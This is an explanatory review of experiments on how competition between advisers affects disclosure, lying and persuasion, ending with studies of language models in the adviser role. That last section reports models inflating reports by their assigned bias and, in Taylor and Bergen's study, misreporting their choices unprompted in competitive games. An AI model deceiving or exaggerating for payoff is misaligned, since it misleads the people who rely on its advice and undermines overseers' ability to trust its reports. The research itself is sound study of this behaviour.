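### Two advisers competing to be chosen

In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2019) tested whether competition between advisers would lead them to disclose more. A journal version, Sheth (2021), reports the same main findings. The 173 participants, mostly undergraduates, took part at the University of Nottingham. In the control treatment, 34 advisers each faced one receiver at a time. In the competition treatment, 70 advisers worked in fixed pairs, and 35 receivers each faced a different pair every round. Everyone kept the same role for 30 rounds and learned nothing about the results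 until the end.

Each competing adviser had their own number from 1 to 5. The receiver saw what both had disclosed, guessed both numbers and named a preferred adviser. The computer then chose which adviser would count for payment, with a 75 percent chance of choosing the preferred one. The chosen adviser earned more the higher the receiver's guess of their number, and the other earned nothing. The receiver earned 110 − 20e^1.4 points, where e is the size of the error in the guess of the chosen adviser's number.

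| Adviser's number | Disclosed, one adviser | Disclosed, two competing advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

The increases for 2, 3 and 4 were statistically significant. Competing advisers had good reason to disclose, because when only one adviser disclosed a number, receivers preferred that adviser in 97 percent of cases. Most advisers with a 2 still hid it.

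Receivers were about as suspicious of silence with two advisers as with one. Their average guess after silence was 2.29 with one adviser and 2.23 with two, a difference well within chance. But competing advisers disclosed more of the middling numbers, so the average hidden number fell from 1.85 to 1.62. Receivers therefore overestimated hidden numbers by 0.44 with one adviser and by 0.62 with two.

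Every five rounds, Sheth asked receivers how often they thought advisers disclosed each number. Receivers were roughly right about low numbers but underestimated how often advisers disclosed high ones, so they thought silence hid a high number more often than it did. Their stated beliefs implied a guess of 1.99 with one adviser and 2.09 with two. They guessed higher than that in both treatments, so they also failed to act fully on their beliefs. This failure accounts for most of the overestimate with one adviser, while the mistaken beliefs account for most of it with two.

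Receivers' guesses after silence fell by about 0.017 per round, or half a point over the whole experiment, even though nobody received feedback. Receivers who got at least one of three reasoning puzzles right had more accurate beliefs about silence than those who got none right.

Receivers with two competing advisers nevertheless earned significantly more than receivers with one (p = 0.010), because a receiver who sees the number can report it. Part of this gain came from choosing between advisers, since a receiver who preferred the one who disclosed was more likely to be paid for an easy guess. When Sheth removed this advantage by averaging the payoffs from both guesses, receivers with two advisers still earned more, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.054). Disclosure alone therefore probably raised earnings.

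### Comparison does not make people suspicious

Sheth had also expected competition to help because a disclosed number next to a blank might remind the receiver that the silent adviser had a number too and chose not to show it. Within the competition treatment, Sheth compared receivers who saw one number and one blank with receivers who saw two blanks. Their guesses about hidden numbers did not differ significantly (p = 0.631).

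One explanation is that the two advisers' numbers and choices were unrelated, so a disclosure by one revealed little about the other's habits. Farina and Leccese studied a comparison that should be more informative, in which a single adviser has two numbers and can disclose both, one or neither. When the adviser shows a 4 and leaves the other space blank, the receiver can see that the person who left the blank does disclose good numbers. In equilibrium, if an adviser discloses only one number, the hidden number is no better than a 1.

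Advisers disclosed 1s and 2s in 33.4 percent of cases when they had a second number, compared with 16.5 percent when they had only one. Overall disclosure rose from 57.2 to 65 percent. But receivers' guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to 3 in both games, as they would have if silence carried no information. With each number equally likely, these disclosure rates imply that more than three-quarters of the hidden numbers in both games were 1s or 2s.

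Farina and Leccese also paid participants to state their beliefs accurately. Advisers with two numbers expected receivers to be more sceptical about whatever they hid, especially when they disclosed only one of the two. Receivers' own beliefs did not change significantly. The advisers disclosed more in response to an increase in scepticism that the experiment did not detect, so the extra disclosure might not last if advisers learned how receivers actually guess.

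### When competition makes buyers less careful

Receivers' scepticism stayed about the same in the studies by Sheth and by Farina and Leccese, but it fell in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition* (Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, 2025). In that experiment the advisers are sellers, the receivers are buyers, and each seller can pick out the most flattering evidence. Competition led sellers to disclose more, but it also made buyers more naive, which offset the benefit. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Behavior in Markets and Teams* (2018), gives the design and results of an earlier version with 160 students at the University of Mannheim.

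Each seller had a product worth between 200 and 1,000 points and knew its value. The seller also had ten pieces of evidence, each a number that differed at random from the true value, typically by up to 100 points either way. The seller could disclose any of them but could not alter them. The buyer knew the seller had ten pieces of evidence, looked at the ones disclosed and made a bid.

The computer drew a price at random from within 200 points of the true value. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the buyer bought the product at that price. The seller received the bid, less a production cost, and so wanted high bids. The buyer did best by bidding what they thought the product was worth. If it was worth 500, bidding 540 instead of 500 only added purchases at prices between 500 and 540, all at a loss.

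In one version, each buyer faced one seller. In the other, four sellers disclosed evidence side by side, and each buyer chose one of them before bidding. Participants played each version for ten rounds and switched roles halfway through. Results are averages in points, except for the first row.

| | One seller | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of evidence disclosed, out of ten | 4.7 | 6.2 |
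| Amount by which the evidence buyers saw overstated the value | 75 | 39 |
| Amount by which buyers marked the evidence down | 67 | 14 |
| Bid minus true value | 6 | 25 |
| Buyer's payoff per round | 40.5 | 42.7 |
| Seller's payoff per round | 58.7 | 59.3 |

For the four-seller market, the second row covers only the sellers whom buyers chose. Buyers facing one seller knew they were seeing a favourable selection and corrected for most of it. With four sellers the selection was milder, but buyers corrected for only about a third of it.

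Buyers were less sceptical with four sellers than with one, even when the evidence was just as selective. When a seller disclosed exactly four pieces of evidence, their average overstated the value by about 73 points in both markets. Buyers marked that average down by 60 points when there was one seller and by 16 points when there were four sellers.

Experience may have helped a little. In the four-seller market, the average markdown rose from 4 points in the first five rounds to 23 in the last five, when the buyers had already been sellers. However, Zhang's regressions showed no significant effect of switching roles.

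The 2018 results show the loss of scepticism more clearly than its effect on buyers' earnings. A buyer who always bid the exact value would earn 50 points a round on average, and missing the value by 25 points would lower that average by less than one point. The average overbid therefore accounts for little of the 7 points that buyers in the four-seller market lost. Most of the loss came from errors that varied from bid to bid. Because prices were random, the difference in payoffs between the two markets could also vary by about 8 points in either direction by chance. The gain of 2.2 points is therefore compatible with a large benefit from competition, and also with some harm.

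### What makes buyers drop their guard

Zhang tested three explanations with 93 new buyers, who saw evidence disclosed by sellers in the earlier sessions. Buyers might have bid generously to reward sellers for being open, so in one game their bids no longer affected any seller. Choosing a seller might have given buyers a false sense of control, so in another game the experimenters assigned each buyer a seller. Or buyers might have believed that competition had made the evidence more balanced, so a third game showed them four sellers who had each faced a buyer without competitors.

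Buyers marked the evidence down by less than 2 points on average in all three games. In the first five rounds of the original experiment, buyers facing one seller had marked it down by 57 points. Removing generosity, choice and real competition had not brought the scepticism back. In all three games, the buyer still saw four sellers side by side. Zhang suggested that the added complexity might matter but did not test this.

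The 2025 paper identifies a simpler cause. Penczynski and colleagues report that describing a situation as competitive instead of monopolistic is enough to change how buyers behave, and that the rise in naivety under competition replicated. They compare this rise to the Peltzman effect, the idea that people who feel safer take more risks, as when drivers who wear seat belts drive less carefully. On this view, buyers see competition as protection and stop protecting themselves. The feeling of safety is an interpretation of the wording effect, which was found experimentally. If the interpretation is right, a firm could profit from making its market look more competitive than it is.

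Buyers do adjust their scepticism when they are unsure how much evidence a seller has. In two further games in 2018, sellers could pay 15 points for five more pieces of evidence, and buyers couldn't tell whether they had. Sellers bought the extra evidence about a third of the time, mostly to have more to select from. Buyers discounted the evidence more than before, and with one seller their average bid was within 2 points of the true value. Koch, Penczynski and Zhang (2025), in *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty*, likewise conclude that buyers adapt quite well to this uncertainty. A hint that the seller may be withholding evidence seems to make buyers more cautious than the presence of rival sellers does.

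### Why the two studies disagree

In both the Nottingham and Mannheim experiments, competition led advisers to disclose more, but they still withheld a good deal, and receivers did not respond properly to the change. The experiments had different results on whether receivers ended up better off, which several differences in design could explain.

Sheth suggests that the results differed because the receiver's task was harder in Mannheim. In Nottingham, an adviser's evidence was a single exact number. A receiver who saw it knew the answer, even if naive about silence, so every extra disclosure replaced a poor guess with a correct one. In Mannheim, the evidence was noisy and sellers chose which pieces to show. A buyer who saw six pieces out of ten still had to correct for the missing four, so naivety still did harm after the seller disclosed some evidence. This explanation is plausible, but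 neither experiment varied the kind of evidence while holding everything else constant.

In both experiments, competition to be chosen rewarded good news as well as openness. In Nottingham, choosing the adviser who disclosed improved a receiver's chances of being paid for a guess that was certain to be right. When both advisers disclosed, receivers usually chose the one with the higher number, which earned them nothing extra. In Mannheim, buyers also favoured openness, and the sellers they chose had disclosed about 1.4 more pieces of evidence than the other three. But buyers were also drawn to high numbers, even though the price rose with the product's value, so a more valuable product was no better a bargain.

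Wording may also help explain the different results. The Nottingham instructions called the participants "S Player" and "R Player", while the Mannheim instructions spoke of sellers and buyers. If describing a situation as competitive is enough to make people less wary, the neutral labels may have kept Nottingham receivers wary. No one has compared the two sets of labels in the same game, so this is a guess. The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, since the Mannheim payoffs in 2018 were too noisy to rule out a benefit like the one in Nottingham.

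Evidence from real markets is mixed too. Ginger Jin, who co-wrote the paper on the one-adviser experiment, found in a study cited by Sheth that American health insurers in more competitive areas became less likely to disclose quality ratings over time. Sheth suspects that the insurers were competing on reputation or price instead, which the laboratory game did not allow. Zhang cites a study of banks in which more competition led to more voluntary disclosure, particularly of bad news.

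### Rival goods and opposing evidence

Neither competition experiment tests Milgrom and Roberts's argument, because each Nottingham adviser had a separate number and each Mannheim seller had a separate product. Advisers and sellers could gain by looking more open than their rivals, but they could not prove what a rival was hiding.

Zhang deliberately left out strongly opposed interests, reasoning that companies seldom publish information about their competitors' products. Competing cigarette companies may each disclose favourable facts about their own brand, but as Zhang notes, Milgrom and Roberts's theory predicts that none will reveal the benefits of not smoking. An adviser who wants people to stop smoking would reveal those benefits, but adding more cigarette companies would not help.

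When two advisers argue opposite sides of a question and hold the same evidence, as in debates where both can quote from the same text, each has a reason to reveal what the other leaves out. The receiver then has less need to interpret silence, so the naivety about silence seen in these experiments should do less harm. It would still matter for evidence that only one side holds and for facts that both sides would rather hide.

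## Experiments where misleading is costly, advisers compete to be chosen, or they commit in advance

Advisers can lie without penalty in cheap-talk games and cannot lie at all in verifiable-disclosure games. Outside the laboratory, misleading someone usually takes effort, such as doctoring a set of accounts, or carries a risk, such as a perjury conviction. These deterrents might make advisers more honest, and a rival might then help keep them honest. Economists have tested this idea, along with two other changes to the basic game. In one, advisers compete to be chosen by the receiver. In the other, they commit to a public test before anyone knows its result.

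### Paying for every lie

Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, made lying costly in a game with 192 students at the University of Trento. In each of 30 rounds, the computer drew a whole number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero. The receiver's correct choice was "black" if the number was positive and "red" if it was negative. Two advisers saw the number, one of whom always wanted the receiver to choose black and the other red.

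Each adviser reported a number and lost about 8.3 points for every unit by which it differed from the truth. Before this penalty, an adviser earned 1,200 points if the receiver chose the adviser's colour and 400 if not. The receiver earned 600 points for a right answer and 200 for a wrong one. In the control sessions, the adviser who wanted red watched but could not report.

Winning is worth 800 extra points, and a lie of 96 units costs the adviser that same amount. A receiver with one adviser can therefore always choose correctly by choosing black only if the adviser who wants black reports at least 96. If the number is −5, that report requires a lie of 101 units, which costs more than the adviser could gain. If the number is 20, the lie is 76 units and costs 633 points, so it is worth telling. The drawback is that the adviser has to exaggerate heavily to be believed even when black is the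 correct choice.

The same outcome is possible with two advisers if the receiver listens to only one of them. But in another equilibrium, the receiver follows the average of the two reports and is right only 62 percent of the time. Theory therefore doesn't predict whether the second adviser helps.

| | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful reports | 56.5% | 49.2% |
| Receivers' correct choices | 72.2% | 74.0% |
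| Points spent on lies, per active adviser | 86 | 91 |
| Points spent on lies, per group | 86 | 182 |

The second adviser made no significant difference to receivers' earnings, and both advisers earned significantly less under competition. The two advisers always shared 1,600 points before the cost of their lies was deducted, whatever the receiver chose, so lying could move points from one adviser to the other but could not increase their total. With two active advisers, each group spent about 96 more points per round on lies, while the receiver earned about 7 more.

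The contest wastes money because each adviser wants to lie slightly more than the other. Suppose the number is 5 and the receiver follows the average report. If the first adviser truthfully reports 5, the second can win by reporting −6, which costs 92 points and gains 800. The first can reverse the result by reporting 7 instead, which costs 17 points, and the second can then respond with −8. Both advisers pay for lying, and the receiver sees two numbers that reflect the advisers' guesses about each other as well as the truth.

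Receivers were right 95 percent of the time when the two reports pointed to the same colour, but only 49 percent of the time, no better than chance, when the reports pointed to different colours. Together with the overall success rate, these figures imply that the advisers disagreed in a little under half of the rounds. Having a second adviser therefore helped receivers judge when to be confident, but this was of little use because they had to choose immediately. A receiver who could postpone the decision or pay for an independent check after a disagreement might have gained much more.

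Competition also worked better when the number was far from zero, where claiming the wrong colour costs an adviser more. Near zero, where either adviser could claim the wrong colour at little cost, a second adviser gave no detectable help. In Albertazzi and colleagues' regressions, adding one lowers the receiver's earnings there by an estimated 26 points or so, though this is not statistically significant. The estimated effect rises by about 2 points for each unit of distance from zero, so it turns positive at a distance of about 12.

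In both treatments, receivers did better than the 50 percent that theory predicts when lying is free. But advisers often reveal more than theory predicts even then, and the experiment had no treatment in which lying was free, so it is unclear how much of the honesty came from the cost of lying.

In *Trust me*, Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter (2025) imposed costs on players for lying, misleading others and being disappointed. These costs led to more and better trade, but competition between sellers cancelled the benefit, according to *Is competition good for trade?* from Caltech's Linde Institute. Albertazzi and colleagues, describing an earlier version of the study, report that competition made sellers lie more often and buyers more credulous. The sellers were competing for a buyer's business, which gives an adviser a different reason to lie.

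### Competing to have a project adopted

Managers competing to fund their own projects know little about each other's, so a second manager can't give a second opinion on the first one's claims. Martínez-Carrasco, Schmidbauer and Hamman (2025) studied this situation at Florida State University in *Project selection with biased advice*. In their basic game, each of two advisers had a project with a 90 percent chance of being worth $2 and a 10 percent chance of being worth $10. Each adviser knew only their own project's value and told the receiver it was "high" or "low". If the receiver adopted a project, the receiver and the project's adviser each earned its value, and the other adviser earned nothing. If the receiver rejected both, the advisers drew new projects and the game continued.

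With only one adviser, the two players would have no conflict of interest, because both would prefer to wait for a $10 project. Adding a second adviser gives each adviser a reason to lie, because one who waits may lose everything to the other.

An adviser can still earn more by being honest. Suppose an adviser has a $2 project and an honest rival. If the adviser calls the project "high", it is adopted 95 percent of the time, so lying earns $1.90 on average. If the adviser tells the truth, there is a 90 percent chance of another round, because the rival probably has a poor project too. Each adviser then has an even chance of eventually earning $10, so honesty earns $4.50 on average.

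Adding a third adviser reduces the value of honesty to $2.70, while the value of lying falls by less, to $1.81. Raising the value of a poor project to $5 makes lying the better choice even with two advisers, since lying is then worth $4.75 and honesty $4.50. Making good projects more common also weakens the incentive to be honest, because the rival is more likely to have one.

In the first experiment, 277 people played one game each. In the second, participants played ten games in changing groups. When theory allowed an honest equilibrium, advisers with poor projects admitted it in roughly 70 to 80 percent of cases. When theory predicted babbling, they still admitted it in 40 to 50 percent. With poor projects worth $2, adding a third adviser reduced honesty by 13 percentage points in the first experiment and 21 in the second. In the second experiment, it also led receivers to adopt more poor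 projects because an adviser had lied. Honesty also declined slowly over the ten games.

Most receivers accepted the first project that an adviser called "high". Between 11 and 14 percent instead rejected everything for several rounds to see which adviser sometimes admitted to a poor project, then accepted that adviser's next "high". This is a sensible way to test advisers, but it worked here partly because receivers lost nothing by waiting. Penalty-free waiting also biases the comparison against larger groups, because even a lone adviser would eventually have a $10 project. If waiting were penalized, more advisers could help the receiver find a good project sooner, which might outweigh the extra lies.

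### Picking the better adviser

*What makes communication informative?*, by Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal, reports an experiment at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul in which a receiver had to pick the better of two advisers. Each adviser had a quality score between 0 and 50, and both advisers knew both scores. The receiver earned the chosen adviser's score, and the chosen adviser earned 50 whatever the score was. Each adviser therefore wanted to look better than the other, and theory predicts that the receiver will ignore both and choose at random.

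The 225 participants, mostly students, each took part in one of three treatments. In the first, each adviser sent a single number for their own score. In the second, each adviser wrote one text of up to 500 characters. In the third, the receiver had three and a half minutes to chat with each adviser in a separate private window.

| | One number | One text | Two-way chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receivers who chose the better adviser | 49.6% | 49.6% | 64.0% |
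| Better advisers' claims about own score that were true | 34% | 91% | 92% |
| Worse advisers' claims about own score that were true | 11% | 7% | 15% |

The last two rows cover only exact claims. When advisers could send only a number, even the better ones usually exaggerated, probably because they expected their rivals to do the same. Free text made the better advisers honest but didn't help receivers, who couldn't tell true claims of high scores from false ones. Only the chat improved receivers' choices, and the improvement was significant.

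Anbarci and colleagues attribute this improvement to exact and consistent claims. They call claims consistent when the two advisers' messages, taken together, point to the same adviser as the better one. Receivers did well when claims were both exact and consistent, and the researchers argue that the chat made this combination more common.

Their own counts only partly support this explanation. The advisers' claims were consistent in 26 of 125 rounds with chat and in 29 of 125 with a single text. They were consistent and included exact scores from both advisers for themselves and their rivals in 12 rounds with chat and 19 with text. Receivers made 18 more correct choices with chat than with text, and 13 of these came from rounds in which the advisers contradicted each other. Receivers were right in 58 percent of those rounds with chat and 47 percent with text. Asking questions may have helped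 them decide whom to believe when the advisers disagreed, though the difference within those rounds is small enough to be chance.

Each participant played only five rounds and received no feedback, so the experiment doesn't show whether worse advisers would learn to handle questions better. Some already handled them by swapping the two scores, which happened in about 30 percent of the chats in which a worse adviser gave exact figures for both.

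### When six means five

Competition can also lead advisers to exaggerate without misleading anyone, if receivers expect the exaggeration. Casella, Kartik and colleagues tested this in *Communication in context* with promises about money. A sender offered to give the receiver part of $10 if the receiver agreed to play, but the offer was not binding. If the receiver declined, each player got $2. In the competitive version, two senders made offers, and the receiver could choose one of them or decline both. The receiver wanted to know how much a sender would really give.

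In Casella and colleagues' laboratory sessions at New York University, the average offer rose from $4.90 with one sender to $5.90 with two, but the amounts senders gave, the amounts receivers expected and receivers' willingness to play did not change significantly. Offers of $6 were rare with one sender and common with two, and the share of people making them who gave nothing fell from more than half to less than a fifth. With two senders, the average amount given after a $6 offer was about the same as after a $5 offer.

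They explain the change by assuming that some senders always keep their word and others keep all the money. A lone sender who keeps promises has no reason to offer $6 if receivers already accept $5. With a rival, a $5 offer may lose to a higher one, so some of these senders offer $6, and a $6 offer no longer suggests that the sender is untrustworthy. The students received no feedback between rounds, and the pattern appeared in the first round, so receivers seem to have anticipated the inflation instead of learning about it from experience.

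Senders and receivers did not always share the new meaning. Under competition, 21 percent of the laboratory offers were $7, and the people who made them gave as little as those who offered $6 without competition. In an online version with smaller stakes, offers rose less, and receivers offered 6 most often believed that the sender would give exactly 6. The laboratory results are also consistent with a small increase in the amounts given, so they don't prove that competition changed only the wording.

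Receivers cannot always undo the effects of competition by discounting what they hear. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2020) found that when people seeking investment had no reputation to protect, competition increased risky lies and never protected investment.

### Choosing a test before knowing the result

The third change is that the adviser chooses a test in advance and the receiver sees both the test and its result, so the adviser cannot lie about the result. A company might do this by publishing the design of a drug trial and agreeing to report whatever it finds. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. The adviser can still influence the receiver by choosing a test that errs in the adviser's favor.

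In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) studied such choices with 197 students at the University of Arizona. The receiver had to guess the colour of a ball drawn from a box with three red balls and seven blue ones. An adviser who wanted the guess to be red chose a perfect detector, a biased one or none. The biased detector showed red for every red ball and for 20 percent of blue balls.

A single adviser should choose the biased detector, which shows red 44 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the perfect detector. When the biased detector shows red, the ball has a 68 percent chance of being red, so the receiver should guess red.

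The second adviser wanted the guess to be blue. After seeing the first adviser's detector and its result, the second could use a similar detector with the opposite bias, which always showed blue for a blue ball but also showed blue for 20 percent of red balls. If the first detector showed red and the second showed blue, the chance that the ball was red would fall from 68 to 30 percent, so the receiver should guess blue.

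The first adviser could then win with the biased detector only if the second detector also showed red. That requires the ball to be red and the second detector to identify it correctly, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 percent. With the perfect detector the first adviser wins 30 percent of the time, so revealing the colour is better. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) shows that this result is quite general. When there are two possible states and the advisers' interests are completely opposed, every equilibrium reveals the state as long as some adviser cares about what the receiver learns. Babbling is therefore ruled out, whereas in cheap talk it remains an equilibrium.

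In the experiment, the second adviser helped considerably, though the first was less open than predicted.

| | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|
| First adviser chose the perfect detector | 25% | 34% |
| First adviser chose the biased detector | 66% | 48% |
| First adviser chose no detector | 9% | 17% |
| Best success rate possible with the results shown | 87.9% | 95.6% |
| Receivers' actual success rate | 86% | 93% |

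Both improvements in success rates were statistically significant. A receiver with no information could be right 70 percent of the time by always guessing blue, so even a single adviser with a biased detector helped. Adding the second adviser halved the share of wrong guesses, from 14 to 7 percent.

About 73 percent of the gain in information came from the second adviser's own test, and the other 27 percent from changes in the first adviser's choice. The first adviser used the biased detector significantly less often. The increase in use of the perfect detector was not significant in the full sample, but it was after Wu and Ye excluded people who often chose no detector. The published version, *Competition in persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2023), lists more frequent use of the perfect detector among its findings.

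The first adviser's caution was reasonable given how the others played. After a biased detector showed red, the second adviser chose the predicted opposing test only 56 percent of the time and ran no test at all 14 percent of the time. When the two biased tests conflicted, 23 percent of receivers still guessed red. As a result, the first adviser earned about the same amount with the perfect detector as with a biased one.

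The design made the problem easier than usual. Advisers had only three options, everyone knew exactly how often each detector erred, and nobody could hide or change a result. The AI companies in Collina and colleagues' model make a similar commitment, but an AI system's errors are harder to state in advance than a detector's.

### What the second adviser added

Adding a second adviser reduced wrong choices from 28 to 26 percent when lying was costly and from 14 to 7 percent when advisers committed to tests. The reduction was smaller in the first case, where both advisers reported a number they already knew. In the Arizona experiment, the second adviser could produce new evidence, and most of the improvement came from that evidence. Pressure from a rival made the first adviser's own test only slightly more informative. If receivers had used that test alone, their best possible success rate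 would have been about 88 percent without a rival and 90 percent with one.

This comparison is rough because the games differed in several other ways. An experiment could measure the two benefits separately by letting the second adviser choose between commenting on the first test and running a new one.

Competition to be chosen helped receivers less. In the project game, it created the conflict of interest and made honesty harder to sustain as the number of advisers grew. In the game with promises, it mostly changed how much people offered when they meant to share the money fairly. The Istanbul receivers gained from questioning the two advisers, since under the same competition they had to guess when each adviser could send only one message.

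## Language models in the adviser's role

The advisers in all these experiments were people, and what receivers learned depended on human habits, such as hesitating to lie or failing to think a step ahead. Language models may have different habits, so Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models as the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's one-adviser game.

### The state plus the bias

Each prompt gave the model the true state (a number between 0 and 1 with six decimal places), the model's bias, and how the receiver's decision would affect the model's payoff. The model then wrote one short message to the receiver. The bias was either zero or upward by 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. Some prompts were neutral, some instructed the model to maximise its own payoff, and some stressed accurate and honest communication without stating what the receiver wanted.

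The researchers fixed this design in advance for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. They later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3. Including follow-up tests, the study collected 39,569 messages. Its averages leave out Llama, which broke the required format in 16 percent of its messages.

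The researchers measured how much messages reveal by dividing the scale into 20 equal bins and calculating how far the messages narrow down which bin contains the state. This measure, normalised mutual information, is 1 if messages always identify the bin and 0 if they carry no information about it. Messages that revealed only whether the state was above or below 0.5 would score about 0.23.

| Bias | Intervals in the best equilibrium | Information in the best equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
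|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

With no bias, every model reported the state exactly. With a bias, the messages carried 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the best equilibrium allows, but most reports equalled the state plus the bias rather than the state itself. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports came within 0.002 of that sum, and at higher biases the reports exceeded the state by about the bias on average. The results were almost the same whether the prompt told the model to maximise its payoff or stressed honesty.

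Only eight of the 32 students Cai and Wang classified added the bias in this way, so the models were much more uniform than the students.

A receiver who knows about the exaggeration can subtract it, so the adviser gains nothing from it. Against such a receiver, an adviser with a bias of 0.12 loses 0.0144 by revealing the state and 0.0496 by playing the best equilibrium. The models' median loss was 0.0163. The excess over 0.0144 is roughly the receiver's loss, which suggests that the receiver typically missed the state by about 0.04, compared with 0.19 in the best equilibrium.

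But these biases were small. Allowing for the different scales, the largest is close to Cai and Wang's bias of 1.2, at which people's messages still had a correlation of 0.90 with the state. None of the language models faced a conflict so large that theory predicts babbling. The receiver also had an unusual advantage, because it was a statistical program trained to interpret each model's messages using examples paired with the true states. An overseer who cannot check the answers has no such examples.

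### A decoding error and a hidden ability

In a follow-up test, the prompt also gave the models the number of intervals in the best equilibrium. The decoder, the program that stood in for the receiver, took the first number in each message and converted it into a decision with one linear formula. This had worked when the messages were plain numbers, but now some models named intervals instead. The decoder took "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, as if both were on the same scale.

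Because of this error, GPT-5.5 received an information score of only 0.17 at a bias of 0.01, even though it stated the correct intervals in 80 percent of its messages. The researchers then wrote separate rules for intervals, interval labels and single values, which raised the score to 0.54, about the equilibrium level. They also checked the text of every message without a decoder. The correction doesn't affect the figures in the table, because nearly all the messages behind them were plain numbers.

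The direct check measured how often each model's messages gave a correct interval. At a bias of 0.12, for example, a correct message places the state either between 0 and 0.26 or between 0.26 and 1. Across the four positive biases, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 in 20 to 64 percent. The four models without reasoning almost never gave one.

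The reasoning models may have remembered a textbook formula instead of working out the intervals. To test this further, the researchers told the models to expect two more intervals than any equilibrium can have. At a bias of 0.12, for example, the models were told to expect four intervals, but the first would need a negative length. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of its messages. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2 percent of its messages. In the rest, it tended to follow the false number, sending labels such as "Interval 9".

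No reasoning model adopted the equilibrium without the hint. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that these models can be strategically vague but do not tend to be. They add that vagueness would not have helped the models, because this receiver could undo any constant exaggeration. The hint increased the models' own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. A model that cared only about its payoff would therefore also have revealed the state, so the experiment cannot show what these models do when hiding it would benefit them.

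### What this implies for two advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested only one adviser at a time, so applying their results to two advisers is an inference. Suppose the state is 0.6 and two models each add their bias to it. If the biases are +0.1 and −0.1, the models report 0.7 and 0.5, and the average is exactly right. If the second bias is −0.05 instead, the reports are 0.7 and 0.55, and the average is 0.625. In general, the average is off by half the sum of the two biases. If the biases are +0.1 and +0.05, the reports are 0.7 and 0.65, and both are too high.

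A receiver who knows the biases doesn't need the second report. Without that knowledge, the receiver learns less from the disagreement than it might seem. Reports of 0.7 and 0.55 imply a state of 0.65 if the biases are +0.05 and −0.1, but other pairs of biases would produce the same gap of 0.15 and imply a different state. If each adviser's exaggeration is constant, an overseer who can verify only an occasional question could still measure it by checking one answer from each adviser, provided that the advisers do not behave differently on those questions.

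A rival might also change the advisers' behaviour. In the Pittsburgh experiments, receivers tended to average two reports, which rewarded advisers for exaggerating by more than their own bias. The language models consistently added their bias once, but they had no rival and may behave differently when competing with another adviser.

### Advisers that learn from reward

In that study, the prompt spelled out each model's bias. A commercial adviser is more likely to acquire its bias in training, where rewards shape its answers and nobody specifies the size of the bias. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) analyses an adviser that learns this way, a program much simpler than a language model. For every combination of state and message, the program keeps an estimate of the payoff from sending that message. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate, occasionally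 tries another at random, and updates the estimate after seeing its payoff. The receiver always knows the program's current strategy and responds in the best way.

When the two players' interests were the same, the program learned to communicate even if it started by babbling. In simulations with 21 possible states, its advice was worth at least 98 percent as much to the receiver as knowing the state exactly. The program never fully revealed the state in these runs, partly because it experimented by sending some random messages. A receiver who knows that some messages are random reacts to all of them more cautiously, and the program then learns to exaggerate to compensate.

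Calvano and colleagues prove that when the bias is more than half a step between neighbouring states, no equilibrium of the cheap-talk game is stable under this kind of learning, so the program never settles on one. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the program sent the same message for a range of high states. For lower states, its messages revealed almost everything, but their meanings kept changing.

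The meanings of the messages shift in a cycle. A program that wants higher decisions gains by sending the message for the next state up. Once it does this for every low state, it sends the lowest message only when experimenting at random, so the receiver reads that message as "about average". That makes the message useful for middling states, and the cycle begins again. At any one time the messages were still very informative, and both players earned more than in the best equilibrium.

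Both studies found advisers that revealed more than theory allows. A receiver could measure a constant exaggeration once and subtract it afterwards, but would have to keep up with a shifting code, and the simulations assumed a receiver who does. Calvano and colleagues suspect that communication would be less informative, and might collapse into babbling, if the receiver learned more slowly than the program. They also found that messages kept something like their ordinary meanings when departing from those meanings carried a small penalty, which would make an adviser easier to follow. Nobody has yet run their experiment with a language model or with two learning advisers.

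### Games in which honesty has a price

Language models are less forthcoming in some games where the truth would help an opponent. Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested 18 models, most now outdated, in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* In the main game, the model chose A or B and sent the other player a free-text message before that player chose. One player won if the choices matched, and the other won if they differed. The prompts did not mention deception. The researchers counted how often a model misreported its choice in the message.

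Every model misreported in at least some versions of the game. Eleven of the 18 misreported more often in the competitive game than in one where nobody could earn anything. Eleven also misreported more often when the other player had not yet chosen and a lie could still affect the choice. Only four misreported significantly more in the competitive game than in a cooperative one. Models that scored better on separate reasoning tests tended to adjust their lying more to the situation. Taylor and Bergen report four of six such correlations as significant, ranging from 0.53 to 0.59. The reminder "lying is morally wrong" reduced misreporting in eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, which stopped entirely.

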